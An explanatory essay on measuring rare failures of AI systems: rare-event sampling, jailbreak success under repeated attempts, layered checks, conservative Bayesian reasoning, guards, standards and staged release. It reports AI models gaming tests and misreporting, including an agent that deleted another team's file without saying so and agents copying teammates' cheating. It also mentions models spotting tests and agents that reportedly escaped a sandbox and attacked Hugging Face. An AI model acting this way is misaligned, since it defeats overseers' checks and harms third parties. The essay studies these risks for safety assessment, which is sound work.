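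Early signs can also be missing when the final failure is easy to score. Liu and colleagues tested their method, which favors unfinished replies that look likely to fail, on a small model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. When they guided the search only by how toxic the text was so far, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the first few words of a story that turns toxic may look harmless. When they used the model's internal activations for the early part, it was 2.16 times as efficient.

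This method's estimates are right on average even with a poor measure. But with a random measure, about nine out of ten runs gave an estimate of zero, and the rest were far too high. A tester who made a single run would probably conclude that the failure never happens.

The sampler also can't pick out the worst 10% of cases if hundreds of them tie on severity. In one RareTrap experiment, two thresholds in a row were 275 tokens, and the researchers reported no estimate after 5,500 runs. The four-step scale for the customer-service agent would often produce ties, so the company would need a finer measure, such as the number of a stranger's details in the draft.

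### One mechanism throughout the tail

Extrapolation assumes that the moderately bad cases and the worst ones have the same cause. This assumption fails for runaway replies. On prompts from its own vocabulary, Qwen3-14B wrote at least 440 tokens about 10% of the time and at least 645 tokens about 1% of the time. If a tester extended this pattern in a straight line on logarithmic scales, each 47% increase in length would make a reply ten times as rare. A reply of 20,000 tokens would then have a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, whereas RareTrap's estimate was about 1 in 300.

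Long answers and endless answers have different causes. A reply of 645 tokens is usually just long, but a model stuck in a loop tends to continue until it reaches the limit. About a third of the replies that reached 645 tokens also reached 20,000. RareTrap could measure this because it kept running the model at each level, while a line fitted to the shorter replies contains no information about loops.

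Jones and colleagues found that many, but not all, of the tails they measured by repeated sampling were roughly straight. They suggest checking how well the extreme-value distribution fits in each case. This check can reveal a bend within the measured range, but not one beyond it. Their forecasts covered prompt sets up to a thousand times as large as the test set, and they think the method could extend to billions of prompts. The further a forecast extends, the greater the chance that a second mechanism comes to dominate.

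Subset simulation can cope with a failure mechanism that changes along the way, but it has trouble when there are several separate mechanisms. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that its samples can get trapped in one region of the possible cases and give an inaccurate estimate. Suppose the customer-service agent leaks equally often to customers who share an address and to customers who write in two languages, but only shared addresses produce many near-failures. The 100 cases kept at the first level might all involve shared addresses. Small changes would rarely turn them into bilingual conversations, so the company would report about half the true leak rate. Repeating the procedure from new starting cases may reveal the problem if some runs find the bilingual leaks.

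### The same use after the test

Both methods also assume that the usage profile stays the same. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of prompts, not changes in the kind of prompt. They note that people may use a model in new settings and that attackers may adjust their prompts in response to its replies.

If the agent's riskiest requests became ten times as common, the worst prompt in 100,000 would be as bad as the worst in a million was before. Based on the fitted line in the example, the leak probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 would rise from about 2% to 5.4%, without any change to the agent. With subset simulation, a change in use affects every probability in the product, starting with the share of conversations that reach the first threshold. The company could track that share after release, because wrong lookups are common enough to count every day.

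Even with the right profile, these methods don't readily give the upper confidence bound that a safety claim needs. Jones and colleagues list measures of uncertainty as future work. *SCARCE* proves that, with 95% confidence, its estimate is no more than 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. This limits how far the estimate can be too high, but a company that says its leak rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs a guarantee that the estimate is not too low.

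### Failures that come without warning

Some failures have no near-failures. Suppose a software fault sometimes gives the agent another customer's record labeled with the right customer's name. The agent has no reason to hesitate and the filter has no mismatch to detect, so the customer always sees the other customer's data. The fault has no effect on the remaining conversations. If this happens in 1 conversation out of 5,000, the leak rate is at least twice what the company's claim allows.

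A first level of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of missing the fault. Subset simulation would then concentrate on conversations with ordinary wrong lookups and drafts, which are no closer to this fault than any others. The method might give a precise estimate of the leaks that have near-failures, which the company could mistake for an estimate of all leaks.

Extrapolation fails for the same reason. A test of 1,000 prompts would again have an 82% chance of including none that trigger the fault. The ten highest scores would then come from other weaknesses, and the line might predict that the worst prompt in 100,000 leaks 2% of the time, but about 20 of those prompts would leak every time. Running each prompt more often wouldn't help, because the fault never causes leaks on prompts that don't trigger it.

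Ordinary representative testing does much better here, because 29,956 conversations would almost certainly include the fault. But if the fault affected only 1 conversation in 10 million, that test would almost certainly miss it too, and the near-failures would still provide no evidence of it.

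## Allow for people who try to cause failures

At a company with 10,000 conversations a day, a fault that leaks someone else's data in 1 conversation in 10 million causes a leak about once every three years. An attacker who knew about the fault could cause a leak every day. The company's claim of 99.99% applies only to ordinary customers, not to people who are trying to get that data.

The ordinary failure rate, Σpf, is an average of how often each kind of request fails (f), weighted by how common it is among customers (p), so rare requests count for little. Attackers choose what to ask, so only f matters to them. In the importance sampling example, the agent leaked data in 9% of the rare household requests. Someone who made only household requests would have a 95% chance of getting a leak within 32 conversations.

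An attacker also learns from refusals. Without feedback, a thief opening a combination lock with three dials of ten digits each may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 30 tries. An agent's refusals can help an attacker in the same way if they show which part of a request caused the problem.

Finally, an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. The company's failure-free test relies on the same calculation, so the number of trials that would expose an agent with this failure rate is also enough for an attacker to break it. At one attempt a minute, 30,000 attempts take about three weeks, or five hours with 100 conversations running at once.

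### How success grows with attempts

In practice, some targets are much easier to break than others, and the success rate of single attempts doesn't show how much they differ. Suppose attackers try a large set of harmful requests on a model, and 1% of first attempts succeed. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
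|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Varies smoothly, with an average of 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row follows a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. (The table uses 0.1 and 9.9.) For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then about

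C × N^(−α),

where C is Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α). If α is 0.1, 79% of the unbroken requests survive each tenfold increase, and if α is 0.4, only 40% do. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted curve applies only to the requests and attack used to produce it. The method also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so an attacker who learns from refusals could succeed more often than predicted.

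Researchers have known since at least 2024 that repeated attempts make a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) more likely to succeed. According to Feng and colleagues, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that success rose sharply with the number of attempts and followed a fairly regular curve, although the steepness varied a lot between models and attacks.

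*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured the increase on 100 harmful requests. These are the results for one automated attack.

| Model | Requests broken with one answer | Requests broken with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4% | 52% |
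| Llama 3 8B with a dedicated defense | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request, but less safe with 50. A buyer who compared the two on single answers would have picked the wrong model for a service that attackers can query repeatedly. The defended model held up best. Its failures were probably concentrated in a few requests, because a uniform 2% chance of failure per try would have led to at least one failure on about 64% of requests in 50 tries. All four models are small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

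### Put a budget in the claim

Because success depends on effort, a claim about attackers needs to state how much effort it covers. The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed amount of effort. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows one attempt for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Jailbreaks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts, and against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures alone don't show how often an attacker would succeed within 50 attempts.

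A budget can also be an amount of time, money or computing power. Beyer and colleagues compare attacks using the same amount of computing power, since otherwise the attack with the most attempts would nearly always look best.

Attackers' skill is harder to put in a budget, but it matters a great deal. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prizes. In one set of its figures, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the most skilled ones.

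Another measure is the effort needed for a first success. Suppose the customer-service company hires 30 testers for 40 hours each, and three of them cause a leak, after 5, 12 and 31 hours. The average of 16 hours leaves out the 27 testers who hadn't succeeded when their time ran out, so the company should report that 10% succeeded within 40 hours and that the median time is longer than 40 hours. It should also report the fastest time, five hours, because a real attacker may be as good as the best tester.

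A company can also measure the share of targets that anyone ever breaks. Gray Swan (2025) reports on a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which the targets were 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behavior by agents. Participants succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts. They could have broken every combination about 64 times, or broken a few thousands of times and the rest never. The share ever broken would distinguish these cases, but it can only rise as the search continues, so it also needs to be measured for a fixed amount of search effort.

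None of these measures includes the harm a successful attack does. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The company might tolerate a trick that takes an expert a week and reveals one order number, but not one that anybody can copy to download the whole customer list.

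### Cheating without an attacker

Failure-seeking tests can also put a system in a difficult situation without anyone trying to trick it. Gray Swan's tracker measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work by cheating instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

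The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Twenty models have scores, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, but the smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal reports that testers repeated each variant five times. With 25 scenarios, that would be 125 runs, so one cheating run would be 0.8% of the total. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

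The 25 scenarios weren't sampled from a log of agents' everyday work, though Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a company's tasks offers a shortcut as tempting as those in the test, and agents never cheat on the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then cheat in about 1 task in 1,600, and Astra in 1 in 125,000. If 1 task in 10 offered such a shortcut, the rates would be 1 in 16 and 1 in 1,250. The company can't determine from the tracker which of these rates to expect.

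Each scenario counts for 4% of the score, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. That scenario might resemble half of one company's work and none of another's, so even the ranking of models could differ between companies.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds a detectable way to cheat into coding and command-line tasks, so a program can identify cheating without relying on a person or a model to spot it. However, the measured cheating rate applies only to tasks where a cheat is available.

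Cheating rates also depend heavily on what an agent sees around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester could therefore report very different cheating rates depending on which of these conditions they measured.

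Government testers are cautious about their own counts of cheating. UK AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and it calls its results lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

A company shouldn't dismiss staged scenarios as unrealistic. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Anyone reading a log of earlier, uneventful runs would have had little warning of this.

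### What a search can prove

One example can refute a claim that a system never fails. If a company says that its agent never reveals another customer's data, a single leaked address disproves the claim, however strange the request that produced it. Skilled testers may find such a request in an afternoon, while representative testing might need millions of conversations to find one.

The same example does not refute a claim of 99.99%, which allows for some leaks. The request may also be too rare to matter. If customers send it in 1 conversation out of 10 billion, the company will see it about once every 2,700 years.

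A failure's rarity in ordinary use is a weaker reason to accept it if someone could gain by causing it. No ordinary customer would send the jumbled prompts that made models write runaway replies in the RareTrap experiments, but someone who wanted to run up the company's computing bill might. People also have a reason to deliberately send a request that reveals other people's data. Once somebody publishes such a request, its share of real use can jump overnight, making any estimate based on earlier logs out of date.

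A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. According to Gray Swan's figures for its contest, about three quarters of the participants found no way to break any model, while the others found 157,308 ways. A company that had hired only people from the first group would have seen no failures. A test could also find no failures because the model detected the test and behaved differently.

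A search that finds no leaks supports a limited claim if the company states who searched and for how long. If none of its 30 testers had found a leak, the clean-test formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 10 similar testers would succeed within 40 hours. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require 29,956 testers, also finding nothing. Neither limit covers someone with better skills, more time or a method nobody has invented yet.

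The company can find out how good its testers are by planting a weakness in a copy of the agent without telling them what it is. If they search for 40 hours and miss it, their finding no weaknesses in the real agent is very weak evidence that it has none.

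## Combine test results with safeguards and other evidence

A company that wants to claim more than its tests support needs another reason to believe that failures are rare. Extra safeguards or knowledge of how the developers built the system can provide one. The best reason is a design that makes it impossible for the model to cause the failure.

### Two checks that each miss 1%

Suppose the company puts two checks between the agent and the customer. The output filter searches each draft reply for other customers' details, and a second language model then reads the draft. Each check misses 1% of the drafts that contain a leak. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives the share of leaking drafts that get past both, 1 in 10,000, only if the two checks' misses are independent.

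That is right only if the checks miss independently. Suppose instead that 5% of leaks are hard to spot, such as phone numbers written out in words. Each check misses 19% of these and only about 0.05% of the rest, which still comes to 1% overall. The share of leaks that gets past both is now about

0.05 × 0.19² ≈ 0.0018,

or 18 in 10,000. This is 18 times what multiplication predicted, although neither check has become any worse.

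In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the two checks' chances of missing a particular leak. If nothing but the difficulty of the leak connects their mistakes, the share that gets past both is

average of m₁m₂ = (average of m₁) × (average of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

The covariance is positive when both checks tend to miss the same leaks. In the example, it accounts for 17 of the 18 misses in 10,000. If each check is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer leaks than multiplication predicts. The company should therefore gain more from combining a program that finds exact order numbers with a model that recognizes paraphrases than from using two copies of one model with different instructions.

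To measure the covariance, the company has to run both checks on the same planted leaks and count the leaks that both miss, because testing each check separately can't reveal it. With 3,000 planted leaks, it would expect both checks to miss about five in the example, but only 0.3 if the checks were independent.

### Why nobody can show independence at very low rates

Aircraft engineers hoped to use the same multiplication to reach failure rates far too low to test. Several teams would each write a version of a program, and the computer would take a majority vote of the outputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the voted system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

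The voted system fails whenever two versions fail together, so it can be no more reliable than its worst pair. To claim one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that every pair fails together less often than that. This takes as much testing as verifying the original claim directly, which was already infeasible.

A long test without a joint failure can also mislead. Suppose each version fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can therefore refute independence but can't confirm it at very low failure rates.

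Experiments did refute independence between versions at higher failure rates. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000, and versions failed together so often that the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments had similar results, although some researchers disputed their credibility.

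A vote among three versions still reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average, according to a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) cite in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The factor would have been nearly 500 if the versions had failed independently, each at the average rate. Daniels and Tudor add that all the teams worked from the same requirements, so writing the programs separately could not have protected against a mistake in the requirements.

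AI systems give engineers no better grounds for assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call multiplying the components' failure probabilities naive because some situations are hard for every component. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving car. Two separately trained vision systems might both have failed there, since probably no training data included such a scene.

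One recommendation is to use redundancy as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a much simpler shutdown system is the last resort. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The other two reduce the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

### What a confident expert can claim

Evidence can also come from how people built a system, including their methods, reviews and analysis of the program. An expert who studies this may be fairly sure before testing begins that the failure rate is low. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how people once reasoned about the reactor software at Sizewell B. They were reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, so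 they proposed to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

To find out when such reasoning is sound, Bishop and colleagues used what is now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The expert states one belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything the expert left unsaid. Suppose the expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is no higher than y. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then

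(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001. The result is about 1%, a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To justify a claim of even 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A few clean tests improve this greatly, because a system that always failed would fail the first one. After n clean tests, the worst case puts the doubt on some failure rate z, low enough to have survived the tests but high enough to matter. The probability of failure on the next use becomes

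[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. For the customer-service agent, with y at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these worst cases for the next conversation, in leaks per 10,000:

| Confidence before testing | No tests | 100 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 101 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
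| 90% | 1,001 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 50% | about 5,000 | 29 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

An assessor who started from a uniform prior would need about 10,000 tests without a failure to bring the estimated failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. The expert who started out 99% confident gets close to that rate with 100, so far fewer tests are needed if the 99% is justified. The expert must base that confidence on evidence other than these tests, or the company will count the same evidence twice.

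No amount of testing can bring the figure below y, because the expert has said nothing about lower rates. The result also applies only to the next use. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst case for one use is not the worst case for a long series of uses, so the company can't use these figures to calculate its chance of going a month without leaks.

### Claims that a fault is absent

An expert can get below y by assigning some probability to the system having no relevant faults. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent can never leak. After 29,956 conversations without a leak, the chance of a leak in the next one is at most about 1 in 107,000, whatever the expert believes about the failure rate of a faulty agent.

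Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to defend the belief that a program may be completely correct than confidence in a low failure rate, even though the first may sound bolder. An engineer can look at a small, simple program, read the analysis of its correctness and conclude that the developers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to argue that a program is too complex to be correct but will fail less than once in 10,000 uses.

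According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of operation without a failure give, on their own, only an even chance of another n. If assessors are also 95% confident that the system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. With that confidence, a manufacturer could test for 10,000 hours to justify the first 100,000 hours in service, then use the record from that period to justify the next.

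Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, accepts that sufficiently simple software can be free of faults, but says nobody can be certain that it is. Developers can be sincerely wrong about their own software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

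A record without failures doesn't replace knowledge of how a program works. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020. A programmer who checked how it handled dates could find the fault in minutes.

An engineer can show that a lookup tool never returns a record with the wrong account number by checking each path in its code, but nobody can check a trained model this way. The model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and they contain no written rule about customer data that an engineer could inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider this well short of the understanding needed for assurance. They suspect that AI components may not qualify for conservative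 Bayesian inference. For uses with modest safety requirements, though, they think that careful choice of training data and checks during operation might justify some prior confidence.

Another difficulty is that language models choose their words randomly. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, almost every possible reply has some probability, however small. If the model's input includes another customer's address, there is then always some chance that the model will repeat it.

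### Take the records away

The company can avoid much of this problem by never giving the model the address. At present, the agent can look up any account. The company could change the lookup tool so that an ordinary program takes the account number from the customer's login and returns only that account's record. The agent might still misread a request or be tricked, but it couldn't reveal other customers' records because it would never receive them.

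Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *guard* for a component that checks or limits an AI system. They recommend guards that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods, so that the safety of the whole system depends as little as possible on the AI. In their example, a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over, regardless of the AI's commands.

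Such a guard also makes it safer to multiply probabilities. Suppose the agent asks for another customer's record in 1% of conversations, and the company is 99% sure that the access program has no faults. If the program has no faults, it blocks every wrong request. If it has a fault, at worst it lets every wrong request through. The chance that the agent receives another customer's record in the next conversation is therefore at most 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Hard cases don't invalidate this calculation, because a program without faults blocks wrong requests in those cases too.

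This figure, however, averages over the company's uncertainty about its access program. The company has only one such program, which either never hands over a stranger's record or does so in up to 1% of conversations. The company should therefore test the program directly with wrong requests. These tests take little compute because no model needs to run, and they are easy to grade because the right answer is always a refusal. If the program refuses all of 300,000 representative wrong requests, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 would succeed. That limit would apply even if an attacker got the agent to make a wrong request in every conversation, unless the attacker found a kind of request that the test left out.

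Several routes to a leak remain:

- A stranger may log in as the customer.
- The database may hold a record under the wrong name.
- The agent may remember something from an earlier conversation.
- Staff may have used real customer records to train the model.

The company needs separate evidence about each of these, but most of them involve ordinary software and procedures that people can inspect.

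The change also stops the agent from helping with an order that someone else in the household placed. If these requests make up 0.1% of 10,000 daily conversations, staff will have to handle about ten a day.

Many tasks don't allow such a clean separation. A self-driving car has to recognize other road users, and a guard that does this well needs AI of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler guard, automatic emergency braking. The American Automobile Association tested current systems and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard may also brake hard for an empty cardboard box. The company's second model, which reads drafts for leaks, has the same weakness as a car's AI-based guard, because the company can't verify it any better than it can verify the agent.

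### What a proof covers

A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The company could try to prove that its access program returns only records whose account number matches the login. The proof would cover every request the agent could make, including those no tester thought of. It would not show that the person at the keyboard is the customer, or that the record under that number is the right one. Zhao also lists errors in the specification and in the proving software as reasons for doubt.

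Proofs about large neural networks are much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for guaranteeing *robustness*, meaning that small input changes don't change the output abruptly, have so far worked only on relatively simple systems. Robustness is also not quite what users need, since a robust model can still be consistently wrong.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a weaker goal for robots and self-driving cars. Instead of proving that a system is safe in every scenario s, developers would prove that

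Σ P(s)f(s) < θ,

where P(s) is the probability of the scenario in use, f(s) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise, and θ is the highest acceptable failure rate. Developers would then improve the system and prove lower limits step by step.

The left-hand side is the ordinary failure rate, so the proof has the same weak points as a test. Developers could estimate it statistically from sampled scenarios, which requires a correct P(s) and enough samples. They could instead reason from a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. He and colleagues warn that such models need explicit assumptions, which can be wrong in rare cases. If the assumptions are cautious enough to cover everything, the limit may be too high to be useful. The paper proposes a research program and does not yet provide such a proof for a real self-driving car.

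### What IEC 61508 requires

The standard IEC 61508 combines numerical targets with rules for development. It sorts safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from one of the standard's annexes. For a function that acts only when needed, the table lists how many uses without a failure would support each level.

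| Level | Probability of failure per use | Clean uses for 95% confidence | Clean uses for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but the annex is only guidance for judging existing software by its record. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard, oddly, sets a reliability target for a safety function without requiring anyone to demonstrate that its software meets the target. Instead, developers follow recommended methods, which are stricter for higher levels. Ladkin and Littlewood think that demonstrating the software's reliability should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done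 it adequately.

They are just as strict about companies that simply plug in the number of hours their software has run. Future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Similar inputs aren't enough, because software can have a hidden maintenance mode that only a certain combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appears in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will fail in a way that its past operation didn't reveal.

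Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, does not let manufacturers convert a software development level into a failure rate. According to Daniels and Tudor, who agree with this position, the standard says that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. The aircraft's systems must still meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but manufacturers support the software's part in meeting it with evidence about how the software was developed.

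The edition of IEC 61508 in force in 2026 dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of the next edition, as described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides AI software into classes. Its general requirements apply directly to class I, but apply to class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. One part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

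### Safety cases

A company that combines tests, guards and proofs has to explain how they jointly support its safety claim. In many industries, companies do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company with the customer-service agent might start with its claim of fewer than 1 leak in 10,000 conversations, divide it into smaller claims about the access program, the login, the test conversations and the grader, and give evidence for each.

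*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published sketches of such cases for AI. In one, the argument is that a model lacks the ability to help with a serious cyberattack; in another, it is that safeguards would control a model even if it tried to cause harm.

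Feakins and colleagues argue that this work concentrates too much on the moment of release. They think it often amounts to saying that a model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want AI developers to record the dangers they identified, what they did about each from training onward, and what risk remains. They also criticize one sketch for placing test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting them.

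Others object to safety cases themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Feakins and colleagues, worries that writing them harms how developers think and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers call a version of this problem "paper safety", in which people fill in the safety case as a form to confirm a decision already made.

Few of these arguments contain a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues say that the vast majority of the analyses are qualitative, and they doubt that many quantitative methods from other industries will transfer easily. They suggest that the safety levels in AI companies' frameworks could play a role similar to SILs, but those levels depend on what a model can do, while a SIL limits how often a safety function may fail. Their example safety case, which covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction,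 has "X%" in place of measured results.

If the company's argument depends on five claims and it is 99% sure of each, its doubt about the whole argument could be as high as 5%. If most of that doubt concerned the login, which the test conversations don't test, running another 30,000 conversations would do little to reduce it.

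## Keep checking after release and after every change

Once the company releases its customer-service agent, it gets evidence that no test can match. The requests and account records are real, and at 10,000 conversations a day, three days of use produce about as many conversations as the company's whole test of 29,956. Real use also shows whether a forecast made before release was right.

After release, every leak harms somebody. Many leaks go unreported, because a customer who sees an unfamiliar order number may ignore it, and the person it belongs to never finds out. If customers complain about only one leak in ten, 30,000 conversations without a complaint support an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,000 on the leak rate.

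### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users or close supervision and loosens the restrictions as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. The system chooses from a list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot began in October 2026, runs for a year and has three stages:

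1. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th prescription, the system prescribes on its own and physicians review its decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review a sample every week.

In the first stage, a physician can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices.

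If the physicians find no errors, the first 100 cases show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and all 500 lower that limit to about 0.6%. (Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes the second stage as covering the first 500 prescriptions. If it covers 500 more, the limit is 0.5%.)

These limits depend on what counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If physicians disagreed with 4% of its choices, the chance that they would agree with all of the first 100 would be only about 2%. Having no errors in the first 100 cases is realistic only for a narrower kind of error, such as a treatment that could harm the patient.

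The size of the weekly sample limits what it can detect. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The plan there is to sample about 10% of the renewals after the early stages. Suppose Nolla's system issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians also review 10%, or 20.

| True error rate | Chance that a week's sample contains an error | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one |
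|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 18% | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2% | almost 3 years |
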